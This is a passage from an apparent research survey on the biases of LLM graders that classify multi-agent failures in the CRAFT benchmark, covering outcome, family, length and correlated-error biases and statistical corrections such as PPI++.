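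In that study, labels for missing or late information were much more reliable than labels for poor reasoning, a central kind of execution failure. But GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o often disagreed in CRAFT about whether the messages were clear enough, so graders aren't reliable on every kind of communication failure.

Labels also depend on the order in which a study applies its categories. In Beesetty's data, half of the failures had evidence for more than one type, and a program gave each failure the first type that matched. Depending on the order, the same evidence led to between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures being labelled as a dropped detail. Order also matters for the definitions of communication and execution failure used here, which put the test of the messages first. Testing the agent first will give a lower share of communication failures from the same answers, so a study should state its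 order and report how many runs had both problems.

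## Which way do graders err, and can failure rates be corrected?

Agreement statistics don't show which way a grader errs. A grader that often calls good messages insufficient mislabels execution failures as communication failures, and one that is too generous does the opposite. Grading more turns averages out random mistakes but not these one-sided ones.

To measure which way a grader errs, researchers need labels they trust more than the grader's. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares several judges with expert labels on 292 runs by web-browsing agents, of which 32% succeeded. Most of the judges were language models that gave a probability of success. They identified only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, although 77% to 89% of the runs they reported as successes had succeeded. These figures imply a reported success rate of roughly 13% to 27%, so these judges underestimated how often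 the agents succeeded.

Nath and colleagues have no human labels for CRAFT, so the direction of GPT-4o-mini's errors there is unknown. Research on other tasks suggests several biases to check for.

### Knowing how the run ended

People judge a decision more kindly when it turns out well. In a survey for *Twin-2K-500* (2025), participants rated a doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when the patient survived and 0.88 when the patient died.

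Language models are also sensitive to outcomes. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for software bugs, then asked other models to rate the agents' work from the traces. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass after the real fix, and still fail after an unrelated change. The judges never saw the test results after the fix or the unrelated change.

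Yan and colleagues measured the ratings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good run scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.728. Its AUC rose by 0.103, to about 0.83, when the prompt also stated whether the test had run and failed on the faulty code.

That fact alone would have given an AUC of about 0.75, because all 208 good tests were among the 722 that ran and failed. The judge's instructions covered only the quality of the work, but the result evidently influenced its ratings. This improved the predictions here because the result was true and relevant. It would be a problem for a question about messages, because the result of a turn also depends on the acting agent.

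An incorrect assessment in the prompt can mislead a judge, even one that can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly. But the judge's prompt included an incorrect negative assessment from a supposed expert, and the judge failed the run with a score of 0.70. Without that assessment, the score was 0.99.

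In CRAFT, the Builder's note and the list of correct moves may reveal the outcome to the sufficiency grader. If knowing the outcome affects how it grades the messages, it will find too many communication failures on failed turns and overlook poor messages on successful ones. Nath and colleagues could test this possibility by grading the same turns with and without the note.

The list of correct moves could have the opposite effect, since a vague message looks clearer to someone who already knows what it should mean. Yan and colleagues found no clear change in AUC when they showed their judge the real fix. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if the judge had become equally generous to every run. To guard against this effect, the grader can write down which move the messages ask for before it sees the list.

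Hiding the outcome from the grader is the safeguard with the most direct evidence. Earlier verdicts also need to be hidden, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that a previous score left in the prompt compromises the independence of the next one. A grader without these clues has to be good at reading traces. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter judge improved on predictions made from the test's visible result and the run's cost, but judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters made no clearly measurable improvement.

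### Favouring familiar text

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family (the same developer and series). Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers, and no judge graded its own output. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which was necessary because reversing the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time.

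A judge may support its own model family more often than others because it is biased or because that family's answers are better, so the difference in support rates doesn't measure favouritism alone. By that difference, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased (16.0 points) and the Yi judge not at all (−0.4 points), but the Qwen answers were the strongest and the Yi answers the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Both judges were biased toward their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Across the four model families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

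Familiarity probably contributes to the family effect. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own model family as to other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

Newer models show a similar tendency. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, finds that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are modestly lenient towards models from their own families. A judge's support for its own wrong answers is harder to interpret. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. A fair test compares the judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for an equally poor answer from another model.

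In CRAFT, GPT-4o-mini grades the messages of three OpenAI models, including itself. Its own Directors rank only twelfth of 15 on sufficiency, so it shows no obvious favouritism. It could still be biased, because a grader from another family might have scored them even lower. The check with GPT-4o can't rule this out, since GPT-4o is also an OpenAI model.

Using a grader from a different family is easy when the team contains only one or two models. CRAFT's 15 Directors come from seven developers, so a single neutral grader would be hard to find. *CAREBench* handles a similar problem by using several judges and fitting a statistical model with separate terms for each judge's strictness, each model's quality and whether the judge and model share a family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which judges were on a panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across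 families.

### When two graders make the same mistake

Graders who make the same mistakes agree more often than graders whose mistakes are independent, but the labels they agree on are less reliable. Suppose two graders each mislabel 20% of turns. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of turns, and about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every turn, and 20% of those labels are wrong.

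Beesetty's maths study fits this pattern. The two models agreed with each other more than with the native speakers, though this may be partly because they shared a prompt. Awuni and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which correlated errors made panels of judges less diverse than one would expect from their size.

Combining models from different families doesn't guarantee good labels. The panel of models from four families matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of 266 comparisons, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 42.1%. The comparisons were difficult for people too, and the two annotators reached a consensus on only two thirds of the original set.

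In CRAFT, GPT-4o-mini is both the Builder and the grader, so if it misreads a message the same way in both roles, the blame would shift to the Directors. Suppose Director 3 gives a clear instruction about its "left", and the Builder translates this into the wrong cell. When GPT-4o-mini grades the turn, it may make the same mistake, decide that the message pointed to the wrong cell, and blame the Director. Nath and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens, but it would be less likely if the grader came from a different model family than the Builder.

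### Length and fluency

Judges often prefer longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as verbosity bias. The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a judge gave the highest rank to the system that made the worst decisions. That system recommended too many interventions in long, confident answers. The result comes from one family of judges on one task.

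For messages between agents, this bias would lead graders to attribute more failures to the acting agent. A grader might accept a long, polished message as sufficient even if it omits the colour of a block, and would then classify the Builder's wrong choice as an execution failure.

The published CRAFT results don't show whether this happened, because Nath and colleagues compared message length with building progress but not with the grader's scores. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a message that gives a block's colour, size and both cells is longer and also more useful.

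Padding provides a cleaner test. In one test, *BabelJudge* (2026) adds extra steps to a correct run and counts how often a judge prefers the longer version. For CRAFT, an experimenter could add a sentence such as "I have checked my wall carefully" to each message. Any rise in the sufficiency score would be bias, because the added sentence contains no information about the next move.

### Good judges are not always good speakers

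It may seem natural to choose a grader that communicates well itself, but the two skills are only loosely related. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models as "speakers", which produce an answer, and as "listeners", which judge one. They used the same items for both roles in three tasks:

- **False assumptions.** The speaker has to reject a false assumption in a question, as in "How old is the current king of France?" The listener judges whether an answer rejects it. Only three models took this test.
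- **Word choice.** The speaker chooses between words such as "the" and "a" when the context makes one more appropriate. The listener judges a finished sentence.
- **Deduction.** The speaker fills in a missing word so that a conclusion follows. The listener judges whether a given conclusion follows.

Many models scored higher as listeners than as speakers. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral-7B was right 2% of the time as a speaker and over 30% as a listener. Qwen-3-14B scored 56 points higher as a listener on word choice. Some stronger models did worse as listeners. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had perfect scores as speakers on word choice but scored 14 and 18 points lower as listeners, and GPT-4.1 scored 28 points lower as a listener on deduction.

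Nath and colleagues cite this study to support CRAFT's design, which gives the Directors the supposedly harder job of writing and the Builder the easier job of interpreting. The results support that division for many models, but Sieker and Zarrieß did not test GPT-4o-mini or the grading of messages between agents. GPT-4o was only slightly better as a listener than as a speaker on word choice, and performed about equally in both roles on deduction.

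The grader's own skill at understanding messages effectively sets the standard for a "competent" reader. A weak grader will reject messages that a competent agent could follow, which inflates the share of communication failures, while a very strong grader may accept messages that few real agents could act on. Researchers therefore need to test a grader on the specific judgement it will make, because neither its general ability nor the quality of its own messages reliably shows how well it will judge.

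### Correcting a failure rate

Researchers can correct a grader's reported failure rate if they know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true communication failures that the grader labels correctly, and specificity is the share of other failures that it correctly labels as non-communication failures.

Suppose every failed turn is either a communication failure or an execution failure. The share that the grader reports as communication failures then consists of the real ones it catches and the execution failures it mislabels.

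Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

Observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels 60% of failed turns as communication failures. The true rate of communication failures is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. As a check, in 100 failed turns the grader would correctly label 45 of the 50 communication failures and mislabel 15 of the 50 execution failures, giving 60 turns labeled as communication failures.

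Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The direction of the error depends on the true rate as well as on the grader. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Apart from sampling noise, the observed rate can't fall below 30%, even if no communication failures occurred.

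The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. At J = 0.6, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate, and at J = 0.1 it becomes a ten-point error.

### Finding the grader's error rates

An experimenter can estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity by planting failures of known cause and counting how often the grader names the right cause. In the block example, the experimenter could create a communication failure by deleting "on top of the blue one" from a clear message, or an execution failure by keeping the message and having the builder make a wrong move.

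*BabelJudge* defines nine ways of altering a correct run and looks for faults the judge misses, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *trajectory-judge* (2026) adds a useful precaution by recording whether each planted fault reaches the judge's input. A similar check should confirm that deleting a detail makes the messages insufficient, since another Director may have supplied it.

Planted failures are easy to make and useful for finding the kinds of failure a grader misses, but they may be more obvious than natural ones. A grader that catches 95% of deleted colours might catch far fewer of the subtle ambiguities in real messages, and a failure rate corrected using the 95% figure would then be wrong.

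Human labels on a sample of real failures are better for correcting a rate. The sample has to cover the exact question, because a grader can be good at one question and bad at another. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the language models were much better at detecting needless repetition than unintended side effects. People also have to agree on what counts as sufficient, or the correction will only reproduce one annotator's standard. Labels from GPT-4o would have the same weakness in CRAFT, since they would correct GPT-4o-mini's rate towards GPT-4o's standard.

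### How two teams can swap places

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two teams, its errors shrink the measured difference in their failure rates but can't reverse it, provided J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is positive and the samples are large. Different error rates can reverse it. For example, team A could appear to have more communication failures than team B when it actually has fewer, if the grader often wrongly calls A's short messages insufficient but rarely makes that mistake with B's longer ones.

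| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of communication failures | 40% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Observed share | 54% | 47.5% |
| Corrected with team A's error rates | 40% | 29.2% |
| Corrected with each team's own error rates | 40% | 50% |

Team B has more communication failures than team A but appears to have fewer. Applying team A's error rates to both teams widens this false gap from 6.5 points to 10.8.

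*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case of this with real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. The correction with shared error rates increased this false deficit to 33.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's.

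Family preference can't explain that reversal, because Gemma 4 31B also put the Gemma model behind, by 11.5 points, when it was the judge. A bias that holds on average may not predict the error in a particular comparison.

A judge can also misrank two closely matched models when its error rates for them are similar. On maths questions, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead of the other model, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two. Mistral Large still scored Gemma 4.6 points lower, again with an interval that excluded zero.

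The same thing could affect the rankings in CRAFT. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at judging one team's terse messages than another's detailed ones, the sufficiency ranking could be wrong. Nath and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o can't rule this out, because both models may have trouble judging the same team's messages.

### Combining human labels with the grader's

Correcting a rate with the formula can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. For a true rate of 50% and a large sample, a grader needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85 each before the formula is more precise than the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

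Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the two kinds of label more efficiently. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 failed turns from one team.

1. Choose 200 of them at random and have people label them. They find communication failures in 52%.
2. Run the grader on the same 200 turns. It reports 62%, which is ten points too high.
3. Run the grader on the other 9,800 turns. It reports 60%.
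4. Subtract the ten-point error from the grader's 60%. The estimate is 50%.

The same calculation can start from the human labels. The grader's rate was two points higher in the sample than in the remaining turns, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly more communication failures than usual. Subtracting those two points from the human figure of 52% also gives 50%.

A newer version, PPI++, multiplies that adjustment by a weight λ (lambda):

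Estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in the sample)

The original method has λ = 1. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which Fiedler gives as approximately:

λ = true rate × (1 − true rate) × J ÷ [observed rate × (1 − observed rate)]

For the grader in the worked example, the weight λ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.625, so the estimate is 52% + 0.625 × (60% − 62%), or about 50.8%. In practice, λ has to be estimated from the labelled sample, because nobody knows the true rate. If the grader is useless, J is close to zero, so λ is too, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

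The next table compares the methods using the same grader and 200 randomly chosen human labels. The margins are for 95% confidence and exclude the small uncertainty in the grader's rate on the other turns.

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.625 | ±5.5 |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels are as informative as about 320 would be without the grader, so the grader reduces the need for human labeling but doesn't eliminate it.

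The older formula's one advantage is that the labelled turns can come from a population with a different failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in this case. Suppose people had labelled turns from another team, where 25% of failures were communication failures and the grader reported 45%, an error of 20 points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 20 points from the 60% reported for the first team and give 40%, although the true rate is 50%. The older formula would still give 50%, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both teams. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly.

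The safest design is therefore to have people label a random sample from every team in the comparison. In the biology case, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a confidence interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion when J is low, since no correction can fully make up for a poor judge. He also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, so readers can see whether the comparison is sound.

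For CRAFT, labelling 50 failures from each of the 15 teams would take about 63 hours at five minutes per turn. If the grader were as good as the one in the example, PPI++ would give a margin of about ±11 points for each team and ±16 points for the difference between two teams. Those margins would be narrow enough to detect a large difference in how often communication fails, but too wide to rank teams that are close together.
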